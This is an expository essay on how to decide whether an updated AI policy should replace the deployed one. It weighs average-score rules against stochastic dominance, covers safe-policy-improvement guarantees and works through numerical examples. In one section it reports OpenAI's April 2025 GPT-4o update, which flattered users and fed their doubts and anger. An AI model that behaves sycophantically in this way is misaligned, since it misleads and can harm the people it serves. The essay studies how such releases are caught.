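# Stochastic dominance or average improvement: which test should an AI policy update have to pass?

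## The decision to replace a deployed policy

In artificial intelligence, a policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions or responses, and today it is usually a trained model. Developers revise their policies often, and each time a person or an automated procedure has to decide whether the new version (the candidate) replaces the version in use (the incumbent). The condition the candidate has to meet is the acceptance rule. The usual rule requires a higher average score. A stricter kind, familiar from the economics of choice under risk, requires stochastic dominance, which means the candidate's whole distribution of outcomes has to be better than the incumbent's, including the rare bad outcomes that hardly move an average. Requiring dominance guards against updates that help most people and badly hurt a few, but it also blocks some updates that would have done a great deal of good.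 The dispute is over whether the protection justifies blocking those updates.

### What counts as an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one large developer decides whether to replace a deployed model. For ChatGPT, engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one candidate model. The candidate goes through automated tests on fixed datasets, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety tests that can block a launch, and an A/B test that compares ratings and usage after a small share of users gets the candidate. In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o did well on the datasets and in the A/B test, but some of the experts felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it, began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and fed their doubts and anger, and concluded that it had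 made "the wrong call". Each change had looked beneficial by itself, which is a reason to apply the acceptance rule to the combined model as well as to the individual changes.

An update can also change the prompt and leave the model as it is. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) analyze systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own prompt. Every rewrite that passes the acceptance rule goes straight into use, so accepting a rewrite means deploying it. A bad version deployed along the way therefore counts against the rule even when the last version is good. Hamm and Zhang report that most such systems keep a rewrite when it raises the average score on a set of validation items.

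The candidate may even be an unrelated model. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a food-delivery business set out to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its customer service with a smaller model of its own. Under every set of business rules and tools in force, the new model must cost less to run than GPT-5.4, have an expected quality no more than a stated tolerance below it, and commit hard violations, such as prohibited actions, no more often. Violations are treated separately from quality, so better quality cannot offset more of them. An individual update must instead achieve a combined test score at least equal to that of the version in service, then perform satisfactorily in an online comparison with GPT-5.4 and receive a person's approval. Otherwise the old version stays.

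### Two ways to be wrong

An acceptance rule can lead an operator to adopt a worse policy or to keep one. The harm from adopting a worse policy shows up in use, as it did within days for OpenAI. The harm from keeping one can be just as real, but it mostly goes unseen because nobody observes what the rejected candidate would have done. In inspections by Jiang and colleagues, the first version of the food-delivery model had a failure rate of 6.42%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Five rounds of updates lowered the model's rate to 1.97%, so an operator that had stayed with GPT-5.4 would have had more than twice as many failures.

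A rule can easily avoid either error if it ignores the other. For example, a rule that rejects every update never adopts a worse policy. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) therefore argue that a rule should be judged by how often it approves bad changes and how often it approves good ones. Some measures account for only one of the two errors. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a gate for updates to clinical models, puts an upper bound on the share of false improvements among the updates the gate accepts, but this measure doesn't count the real improvements the gate rejects.

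*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) puts the two errors into one inequality. Let a proposed update be beneficial with probability π, with mean gain G if it is beneficial and mean loss L if it is not, and let the gate accept beneficial proposals with probability α and harmful ones with probability β. The expected change to the deployed system is positive exactly when

παG > (1 − π)βL.

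If one proposal in five helps, and gains and losses are of equal size, a gate that passes 80% of the helpful proposals must stop more than 80% of the harmful ones to produce a net gain. Adding another test helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the existing tests. If two tests each pass 10% of harmful proposals, together they pass 1% if their mistakes are independent and 10% if their mistakes are identical. The inequality, however, concerns only averages. L is a mean loss, so it is the same for a hundred small regressions as for one disaster of the same total size.

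An experiment by Hamm and Zhang shows how the errors trade off in practice. They let a language model edit an already strong prompt, with 100 decisions per run. When they accepted any edit with a measured gain, 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain on separate test items, and in 7 of 10 runs the average fell by more than 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at some point. Requiring a gain of two standard errors (twice the typical sampling error) stopped those falls, but it cut the total improvement from 0.037 to 0.013, and two of the ten runs accepted no edits.

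Statistical convention already favours the incumbent. In medicine, a new treatment normally replaces the standard one only if a hypothesis test rejects the idea that they are equally good, with a 5% chance of switching wrongly and a 10–20% chance of staying wrongly. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a cancer example in which patients live one year on average with the standard treatment and either four months or five years with the new one. If the standard treatment is better, the expected loss from using the test is 0.05 × 2/3 of a year, or about 12 days. If the new treatment is better, the expected loss is 0.20 × 4 years, or nearly ten months. Swapping the two error rates would reduce the larger loss to a fifth of a year. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) objects more generally that the theory of testing gives no reason for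 the conventional error rates and ignores the size of the losses. A dominance rule favours the incumbent much more than a 5% test does, so the objection applies to it with more force, unless the losses from a wrong switch are the larger ones.

Errors also accumulate, because each accepted candidate becomes the next incumbent. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer of diagnostic software whose successive versions each lost a little sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and gained half as much specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), or the reverse. Under a rule that allowed small losses and compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended well below where they started.

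### Scores and distributions

All of these rules presuppose a score, a number given to one outcome, higher being better. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, call it the return. A policy does not have one score. It meets different requests, and it often responds to the same request in different ways, so its score is a random variable S with a distribution. The distribution function F gives, for each threshold x, the probability that the score is at or below it:

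F(x) = P(S ≤ x).

Reading the function in the other direction, from probability to score, gives the quantiles. The 10% quantile is the score below which a tenth of outcomes fall or, when many outcomes share a score, the lowest score at which F reaches 0.10. The 50% quantile is the median. The mean, or expected score, is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability.

A single summary number always loses information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out that a few outlier tasks can dominate a mean, while a median can stay the same even if scores on nearly half the tasks are zero. They recommend showing the distribution as well. The loss is more serious for safety. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) average AI agents' ratings for consistency,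 robustness and predictability, but deliberately exclude safety because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. They treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

### Responses, tasks, users or training runs

Whether outcomes are counted by response, conversation or user can change the verdict. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.07% of active users did. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. These figures measure distress among users, not failures by the model, but failure rates can depend on the unit in the same way. Suppose the incumbent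 and a candidate each give ten harmful responses in every 10,000, but the incumbent's all occur in one conversation while the candidate's occur in ten different ones. The policies have the same rate of harmful responses, but the candidate produces ten times as many conversations with at least one harmful response.

For most assistants, a single response is probably too small a unit of comparison. Jiang and colleagues train on complete conversations because a reply that is right at one stage of an order can be wrong at another. Safeguards can also weaken as an exchange goes on, as OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of medical self-treatment requests, therefore reports both the rate of unsafe responses at each of three turns and the share of conversations with at least one unsafe response. Averaging scores within a conversation can hide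 a harmful response before two policies are compared. If a harmful response scores −100 and an excellent one 100, a conversation with nineteen excellent responses and one harmful one averages 90.

Pooling results over all attempts can also hide differences between tasks. One agent may fail every time on a fixed tenth of its tasks, while another may fail one time in ten on any task. Their distributions over all attempts are identical, and as Rabanser and colleagues note, they cannot be distinguished by accuracy, only by repeated runs of the same task. A customer whose task falls in the fixed tenth would always get a failure from the first agent but a success nine times in ten from the second.

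Using too fine a unit of analysis also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A/B tests usually assign whole users to one version or the other but often report figures per page view, as *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) describes, and one user's page views are not independent. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examines 202 conversations from four users, in which 67 pairwise findings looked significant when every turn counted as a separate observation. Only 35 remained significant with the conversation as the unit, and 26 with the user, though four users are too few for more than a rough check.

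*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates variation within one training run, between runs of the same algorithm, and between repeated trials of one finished policy. Variation between runs can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five models trained on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, and found that their harmfulness scores differed, in some cases substantially. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers normally report. A developer who is about to deploy one trained model can ignore this variation, because the run is over and the model can be tested directly, but a developer who approves a training recipe and will retrain with it every month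 has to account for it.

### One incumbent and three candidates

The rules are easier to compare with a small example in which each whole task, from request to final result, scores −100 (serious harm), 0 (useless), 50 (adequate) or 100 (excellent).

| Policy | −100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | Mean | Rules that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 59.9 | – |
| Candidate A | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 67.2 | mean |
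| Candidate B | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 60.9 | mean, second-order |
| Candidate C | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 61.9 | mean, first-order, second-order |

The incumbent's distribution function is 0.001 at −100, 0.100 at 0, 0.700 at 50 and 1 at 100. The incumbent and every candidate have a median of 50, so comparing medians would not distinguish them.

The mean-improvement rule accepts all three candidates and ranks A first by a wide margin. First-order dominance requires that, for every threshold, the candidate be no more likely than the incumbent to score at or below it. Only C meets this requirement. Second-order dominance requires that the candidate's expected shortfall below every threshold be no larger than the incumbent's, which B and C both satisfy. Both dominance rules reject A, so the largest mean gain available under either is C's 2.0 points, compared with A's 7.3.

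Over a million tasks, switching to A would produce 100,000 more excellent results and 52,000 fewer useless ones, but also 3,000 cases of serious harm instead of 1,000. The rate of harm depends on the unit. If the same probabilities applied to independent responses in conversations of twenty responses each, about 2.0% of conversations with the incumbent would contain a serious harm, compared with about 5.8% with A. The mean includes the extra harm, weighted by its score, and would favor the incumbent only if serious harm scored below −3,750 instead of −100. The dominance rules would reject A, because under them no number of excellent results can offset the 2,000 additional cases of serious harm.

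## Guarantees of improvement on average

Under a mean-improvement guarantee, a candidate's expected score is, with a stated probability, at least as high as the incumbent's or no more than a small tolerance below it. Reinforcement learning researchers obtain this guarantee in two main ways. They can limit how far an update moves from the incumbent, so that a formula rules out a fall in the mean, or they can test a finished candidate and accept it only if a cautious estimate of its mean is high enough.

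### The performance difference formula

The first approach goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, who used an exact formula for the difference between two policies' expected returns. Suppose a system works through a task in steps, and at each step it is in some state s and takes some action a. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then following the incumbent, minus the expected return from following the incumbent from s onward. If J is the expected return, b the incumbent and c the candidate, then

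J(c) − J(b) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

The average is over the states and actions that the candidate encounters. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

To see why this holds, we can forecast the final return at every step as if the incumbent were about to take over. The forecast equals the incumbent's mean return before the candidate's first step and the return the candidate actually earned after its last. Each advantage is the expected change in the forecast from one step, so the advantages add up, on average, to the whole difference in mean return.

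The formula weights each state by how often the candidate reaches it. An action that loses 100 points in a situation that arises in one task in a thousand lowers the mean by only 0.1, so a gain of 0.2 points on every task outweighs it. Kakade and Langford had a different concern about this weighting, which was that training can neglect unlikely states that a much better policy would need to visit. Their method therefore starts tasks from a more even spread of states and guarantees improvement in the average over those starts. They concede that a single update cannot always improve both that average and the ordinary one.

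Nobody can evaluate the formula before running the candidate, because it depends on the states the candidate will reach. Kakade and Langford's solution was to use the states the incumbent reaches and allow for the error. Their new policy follows the candidate with a small probability λ at each step and the incumbent otherwise. Let Ā be the average advantage of the candidate's actions over the incumbent's states, and M the largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any one state. Then the gain is at least

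λ / (1 − γ) × [Ā − 2λγM / (1 − γ(1 − λ))].

Any positive Ā guarantees a gain in the mean if λ is small enough, but switching to the candidate outright (λ = 1) can lower the mean substantially. The guaranteed updates are tiny. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and Ā = 0.1, Kakade and Langford's rule sets λ at 0.0025, so the new policy departs from the incumbent about once in 400 steps, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

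Training methods for language models still take their justification from a descendant of this bound, as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for responses of up to T tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time):

J(c) − J(b) ≥ L − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

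Here L is the gain estimated from the incumbent's own responses, ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and D is the largest shift in next-token probabilities in any context. The penalty grows with the square of the response length, so it dominates the bound for long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 4,096 tokens, a very small change at each token and a maximum reward of 1. The classical bound allows an error of 1,677. The paper's best bound, which requires further assumptions about the size of the change, allows an error of 4.1. That is still about four times the largest possible reward, so only smaller updates could get a useful guarantee.

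Everyday training is even looser. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled token, as Qi and colleagues describe. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundredfold change and triggers the limit, although it moves little probability. Cutting another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves far more but can stay within the limit. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of Kakade and Langford's method keeps its guarantee at each step when the policy's values are approximations, as they are with neural networks. A developer who wants assurance about a large model's mean therefore has to test the finished candidate.

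### Testing a candidate on logged data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned such a test into a complete acceptance rule. The user sets a minimum mean, typically the incumbent's, and an error rate δ, typically 5%. The data are trajectories, each a full record of the states, actions and rewards in one task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
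2. Use the training set to choose one candidate, preferring the highest estimated mean among policies that look likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's mean, a figure that will exceed the true mean with probability at most δ.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the incumbent stays.

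The split matters because searching for a policy and testing it on the same data inflates the error rate. If a developer tests two bad policies at the 5% level and accepts either one that passes, the chance of accepting a bad policy can reach 10%, and a real search covers far more than two policies.

Since the incumbent produced the data, Thomas and colleagues have to estimate the mean return of a policy that has never run. They multiply each trajectory's return by a weight, which is the probability that the candidate would have taken those actions divided by the probability that the incumbent would have. If the candidate is twice as likely to take one of the actions and equally likely to take the others, the trajectory counts double. The weights become erratic over many steps, and the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A developer who can safely run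 the candidate on test tasks can skip the weights and compare scores directly.

Thomas and colleagues tried three kinds of lower bound. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions but is very cautious. A t-test assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. A bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to see how much the mean varies. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley, the concentration inequality needed 900 trajectories to certify an improvement, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. Less than 0.6% of trials ended in a wrong acceptance, and none did on a small grid or in a simulation of online advertising built from a large company's data. Kakade and Langford's method needed more trajectories to make one change on the grid than Thomas and colleagues' plots could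 show.

The guarantee assumes that the future resembles the logged past, and it covers only one update at a time. Over twenty updates at 5% each, the error rates add up to 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of at least one mistake. Keeping the minimum at the original policy's mean gives some protection against bio-creep, because every new version has to meet the same minimum.

### Keeping the incumbent where data are thin

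In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) build caution into the candidate policy itself, whereas a test judges the candidate as a whole. They count how often each action occurs in each state in the logged data. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability of taking that action. Elsewhere, it can choose whatever looks best in a model of the environment estimated from the data. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy's mean is at most a small tolerance below the incumbent's, and that this tolerance shrinks as the threshold rises.

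Their experiments repeated data collection, training and evaluation 100,000 times on a 25-cell grid, where the incumbent scored 0.4 and the best possible policy scored 0.6. Ordinary training beat the incumbent on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets. The incumbent took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them, and if an example happened to turn out well, ordinary training overestimated the action. Policies that fell back on the incumbent almost always stayed safe, even in the worst 1% of runs. In a helicopter simulation with neural networks and 300 runs, ordinary training made the mean significantly worse, while the new method improved it. With a threshold of at least 8, the new method also improved the average of the worst 10% of runs.

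The proof requires far more data than these experiments used. For the grid, with a tolerance of 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from gives about eight million observations of every action in every state, but thresholds of 10 or 20 mostly worked. In randomly generated environments with a weak incumbent, ordinary training did better than the cautious method on small datasets, both on average and in its worst runs.

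In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine a fallback to the incumbent policy with a test for improvement, in a setting where the policy decides whether to treat each person. Their algorithm finds a set of policies that perform nearly as well as the best one on the training data, and abstains on people about whom those policies disagree. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often it does so. The incumbent decides the abstained cases, and the combined policy passes if the lower bound on its mean gain over the incumbent is positive on fresh data. The abstained cases add nothing to this gain, because both policies make the same decision on them. The researchers try up to five bonuses in turn and make the test stricter to account for the repeated attempts.

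In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, with the error rate set at 5%, the method adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than the procedures of Thomas and colleagues, and those improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, simply testing whichever policy had the best estimated mean worked better.

Counting visits to each state does not work when the states are images or conversations. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) instead train a world model, a learned simulator of the environment, and limit the ratio between the new and old probabilities of every action. They prove that the true gain in mean return is at least the gain in the simulator minus an error term that grows with the simulator's prediction errors on the incumbent's data, the length of a task and the size of the update. The update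 must be limited because a policy that changes too much reaches states where the simulator had little training data and may be badly wrong. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, their algorithm improved on PPO and on an earlier method with a similar simulator. The practical version discourages large changes but does not forbid them, so the proof supports the algorithm's design more than it guarantees that any particular update is an improvement.

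### Confidence in the mean and the spread of outcomes

In all these methods, "high confidence" refers to error in estimating a mean. Thomas and colleagues describe a policy's safety as "a statement about our belief" given the data, not about the policy itself. Certification at 99% means that if a developer repeated the procedure with new data, at most 1% of the runs would accept a candidate whose mean is too low. It does not mean that 99% of users will be better off, or that only 1% will be harmed.

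Collecting more data reduces the uncertainty about a policy's mean score but does not change the spread of its outcomes, as candidate A from the numerical example shows. A's scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points, as do the incumbent's, and its mean is 7.3 points higher. If each conversation contains one task, a one-sided 5% test needs about 210 conversations per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. A 1% test, which corresponds to certification at 99%, needs about 340. With 10,000 per policy, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.4 points, and the gain is beyond reasonable doubt. But A's rate of serious harm is still three in a thousand, three times the incumbent's.

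Laroche and colleagues draw the same line when they separate parametric uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how the environment works, from internal uncertainty, which remains even when one knows it perfectly. They address only the first. Their results include the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst given fraction of outcomes. Each outcome is the mean performance of one trained policy, so a poor CVaR shows that some datasets led to policies with low means, not that the worst-off users were harmed. A policy that served most people very well and badly hurt one in a thousand could rank among the best runs.

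### The price of harm

A mean can account for rare harm if the harm has a low enough score. In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) present a method that aims never to let the mean fall during training. They explicitly assume that any damage is "entirely encoded in the scalar reward signal". Under that assumption, a policy with a higher mean is safer in the relevant sense, but if the reward omits some of the damage, the guarantee can hold while safety gets worse.

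An example by Delgrange and colleagues shows how much the average depends on the size of the loss assigned to a bad state. An action earns 2 points in a common state and loses 2/ε points in a state that occurs with probability ε. If ε is 1%, the loss is 200 points, and always taking the action yields an average of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02, ignoring discounting. The negative average correctly counts against the action. If the designers had set the loss at 100 points, the average would have been +0.98, even though the same people would have ended up in the bad state just as often.

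For candidate A, the break-even price is easy to find. Apart from serious harm, A gains 10 points from more excellent results and loses 2.5 from fewer adequate ones, a net gain of 7.5. It adds 0.002 to the probability of serious harm. The means are therefore equal when a serious harm scores

−7.5 / 0.002 = −3,750.

In general, the break-even penalty for a serious harm is the average gain from all other outcomes divided by the added probability of that harm. One excellent result offsets one serious harm at the example's original score of −100, but it takes 37.5 excellent results to offset a harm scored at −3,750.

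| Score for serious harm | Incumbent's mean | A's mean | A's gain | Conversations per policy to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 59.9 | 67.2 | 7.3 | 210 |
| −1,000 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 1,300 |
| −3,000 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 1.5 | 108,000 |
| −3,750 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 0 | – |
| −5,000 | 55.0 | 52.5 | −2.5 | 103,000 |

The last column uses the same 5% error rate and 80% chance of detection throughout. A large penalty for serious harm makes the mean much harder to estimate, because a few rare events account for most of the variation, and it makes the simpler tests unreliable. Suppose serious harm scores −5,000, so that A really is worse, and a developer compares 210 conversations per policy. In about 43% of such comparisons, neither policy causes any serious harm, and in those A looks 7.6 points better on average. A t-test with a nominal error rate of 5% would then wrongly accept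 A more than a third of the time, because samples that miss rare harms make a policy look better than it is. Thomas and colleagues found the t-test too cautious in small samples, but their data had rare high values, and missing those makes a policy look worse than it is.

Realistic scores for serious harm also tighten the bounds on update size, so a developer can certify only much smaller updates. In Qi and colleagues' formula, the penalty is proportional to the largest possible reward or loss, so changing the score for serious harm from −100 to −3,000 multiplies the penalty by 30.

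Outcome data can't determine how many excellent answers make up for one serious harm. Someone has to decide, and people often do so by default when they choose a rating scale. If users can only mark a response as good or bad, a useless answer and a dangerous one receive the same score. The food-delivery business avoided this decision by limiting hard violations separately from average quality, but an operator that does this no longer relies on the mean alone.

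## First-order stochastic dominance over the incumbent

First-order stochastic dominance requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, not a numerical value for serious harm. A candidate passes only if nobody who agrees with the ranking could prefer the incumbent's distribution, whatever weight they give to each outcome.

### The definition

Let F be the incumbent's distribution function and G the candidate's. The candidate dominates if

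G(x) ≤ F(x) for every threshold x.

The candidate dominates the incumbent if, for every threshold, it is no more likely than the incumbent to score at or below that threshold. Under this definition, two policies with the same distribution dominate each other, so an operator who wants an improvement also requires a strict inequality at one or more thresholds.

The same condition can be written with quantiles:

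G⁻¹(p) ≥ F⁻¹(p) for every p between 0 and 1,

where F⁻¹(p) and G⁻¹(p) are the p-quantiles of the incumbent and the candidate. The candidate's median has to be at least as high as the incumbent's, and so do its 1% quantile, its 99% quantile and all the others. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, explain the idea with heights. If men are taller than women in this sense, a short man would seem less short among women, a man of medium height would seem tall, and a tall man would seem taller still.

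For the policies in the numerical example, the distribution functions are as follows, with the violations in bold.

| Threshold | Incumbent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.001 | **0.003** | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| 50 | 0.700 | 0.600 | **0.750** | 0.680 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Candidate A fails at the lowest threshold. Only its quantiles between 0.1% and 0.3% are lower than the incumbent's, but any lower quantiles are enough to fail the test. Candidate B causes no more serious harm than the incumbent and cuts useless results from 9.9% to 2.9%, but it fails because it gives fewer excellent results. First-order dominance is as strict about the best outcomes as about the worst, so it is not specifically a safety rule. Candidate C passes at every threshold. Its quantiles between 8% and 10% rise from 0 to 50, those between 68% and 70% rise from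 50 to 100, and the rest stay the same.

### Why everyone who shares the ranking agrees

A utility function gives each score a value, and it is non-decreasing if a higher score never has a lower value. The central theorem about first-order dominance is that the candidate dominates the incumbent exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every non-decreasing utility function, as long as the expectations exist.

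The proof uses step functions. A step function at x equals 0 for scores up to x and 1 for scores above it, so its expected value is the probability of scoring above x, which is 1 − F(x) for the incumbent and 1 − G(x) for the candidate. If the candidate's expected utility is at least as high as the incumbent's under every non-decreasing utility function, the same is true for every step function, so G(x) ≤ F(x) at every x.

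For the other direction, we can build any non-decreasing function out of steps. Let r₁ be the value of moving from serious harm to a useless result, r₂ the value of moving from useless to adequate, and r₃ the value of moving from adequate to excellent. Then the expected utility of a policy in the example is

u(−100) + r₁P(S > −100) + r₂P(S > 0) + r₃P(S > 50).

None of the three values can be negative, so a candidate that is at least as likely as the incumbent to clear each threshold has at least as high an expected utility. The same argument extends to continuous scores by using more and smaller steps and taking a limit.

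Written this way, the gains over the incumbent show where people could disagree:

- A: −0.002r₁ + 0.05r₂ + 0.10r₃
- B: 0.07r₂ − 0.05r₃
- C: 0.02r₂ + 0.02r₃

C's gain can't be negative. B is worse than the incumbent for anyone who thinks the move from adequate to excellent is worth more than 1.4 times the move from useless to adequate. That view is reasonable for work such as computer programs, where a nearly correct result may be of little use. A is worse than the incumbent for anyone who puts r₁ above 25r₂ + 50r₃. With the original values of r₂ and r₃, that threshold is 3,750 points, the break-even penalty for a serious harm found earlier.

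A candidate that dominates the incumbent also has at least as high a mean score, because dominance implies at least as high an expected value for every non-decreasing function of the score, including the score itself. A higher mean doesn't guarantee dominance, as A and B show. A candidate also fails the dominance test if it has any chance of scoring below the incumbent's worst possible result.

### Changing the scale of the score

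If a developer replaces every score s with h(s), where h is strictly increasing, the dominance test gives the same result. An outcome is at or below x on the old scale exactly when it is at or below h(x) on the new one, so the probabilities being compared don't change. Rescaling can, however, change the decision under the mean-improvement rule. Scoring serious harm at −5,000 reverses the decision on A. Scoring an excellent result at 200 instead of 100 reverses the decision on B, whose mean would be 85.9 against the incumbent's 89.9.

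This matters because many scores come from reward models, which developers train on human comparisons between responses. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. These comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a developer who only wants to pick the best response just needs a reward function that puts the responses in the right order. The distances between such a function's scores are arbitrary, so their average means little, but a developer can still use them to check dominance.

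This advantage has two limits. First, the same function h has to apply to every outcome. If people only compared responses to the same prompt, each prompt's scores include their own arbitrary constant. Suppose the incumbent scores 1 on one prompt and 2 on another, while the candidate scores 3 and 1.5. The candidate dominates, because its scores in order are 1.5 and 3, against 1 and 2 for the incumbent. Now add 10 to every score on the first prompt. The candidate's lowest score is still 1.5, but the incumbent's is now 2, so dominance fails. The mean gain is 0.75 in both cases, so the mean is more robust here.

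Dominance also depends on which outcomes the scale distinguishes. If raters record both serious harm and useless results as "bad", the incumbent has 10% bad results and A has 5%. A also has fewer results that are adequate or worse, so it dominates the incumbent. A passes even this strict rule because the scale doesn't separate serious harm from useless results.

### Unranked pairs and long chains

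Dominance is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. The incumbent and the three candidates form six pairs, and dominance ranks only one of them, C and the incumbent. Agarwal and colleagues report that dominance is rare on reinforcement learning benchmarks with many tasks, because the curves for two methods' score distributions often cross several times.

A rejection therefore doesn't show that the candidate is worse. The incumbent doesn't dominate A or B either, and it stays only because it was there first. Often no policy dominates all the others, so *Beyond Expectations* (2024), which proposes training models with dominance as the criterion, has to define the best model in another way.

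The order in which candidates arrive can also change the outcome. A fourth candidate might have the same rates of serious harm and excellent results as the incumbent, but 4.9% useless results instead of 9.9%. It would dominate the incumbent, and its mean of 62.4 would be slightly above C's 61.9. But if the operator had already accepted C, the new candidate would fail because C gives more excellent results, and the operator would keep the policy with the lower mean.

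Dominance is also transitive. If one update dominates the incumbent and a second dominates the first, the second dominates the original incumbent, because neither update raises the distribution function at any threshold. After fifty accepted updates, the rate of serious harm can be no higher than it was at the start, which rules out the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues simulated. A strict mean-improvement rule is also transitive, but it protects only the mean, so every update in the chain could add some serious harm. Both guarantees assume that the score and the mix of requests stay the same, and that the operator knows the true distributions, though in practice the operator has only samples.

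### Normal distributions with different spreads

Normal distributions show how demanding first-order dominance can be. The p-quantile of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ + σz, where z is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The candidate's quantile minus the incumbent's is therefore

(μ_c − μ_b) + (σ_c − σ_b)z,

with c for the candidate and b for the incumbent. As p goes from 0 to 1, z goes from minus infinity to plus infinity. Unless the standard deviations are equal, the difference has to be negative at one end or the other, so two normal distributions with different variances never have a ranking, no matter how far apart their means are.

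Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues give the example of a change from the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), to N(0.337, 1.5²). The mean rises by 0.337, but every quantile below the 25th percentile (z = −0.674) falls. The 10% quantile drops from −1.28 to −1.59, and the 1% quantile from −2.33 to −3.15. If the spread grew further while the mean stayed at 0.337, the share of falling quantiles would approach one half. A t-test can therefore find a higher mean even when almost half of the quantiles have fallen.

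A candidate with a narrower spread fails in the upper tail instead. If the incumbent is N(0, 1) and the candidate is N(2, 0.9²), the candidate has a much higher mean and is more consistent, but its quantiles are lower beyond z = 20, where the standard normal distribution has a probability of less than 10⁻⁸⁸. An operator would never observe the difference and should not care about it. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues accordingly describe dominance as too rigid and propose measures of how nearly it holds.

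Real scores usually have a minimum and a maximum, and one policy can then dominate another even if their spreads differ. In the numerical example, C dominates the incumbent although its standard deviation is 29.6 points and the incumbent's is 30.4. The result for normal distributions is more relevant to scores with long tails than to most rating scales.

### A better distribution can still leave people worse off

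Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues present their example as a new training program for athletes and interpret the 25% as the share who do worse under it. That interpretation assumes that more talented athletes do better under both programs, so everyone keeps the same rank. An AI update isn't guaranteed to preserve users' ranks. A user who gets one of the worst results from the incumbent may get one of the best from the candidate, and the reverse may happen to another user.

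Suppose three users score 1, 2 and 3 with the incumbent, and 3.5, 1.5 and 2.5 with the candidate. From lowest to highest, the candidate's scores are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so every quantile rises by half a point and the candidate dominates. But only the first user is better off, and the other two each lose half a point.

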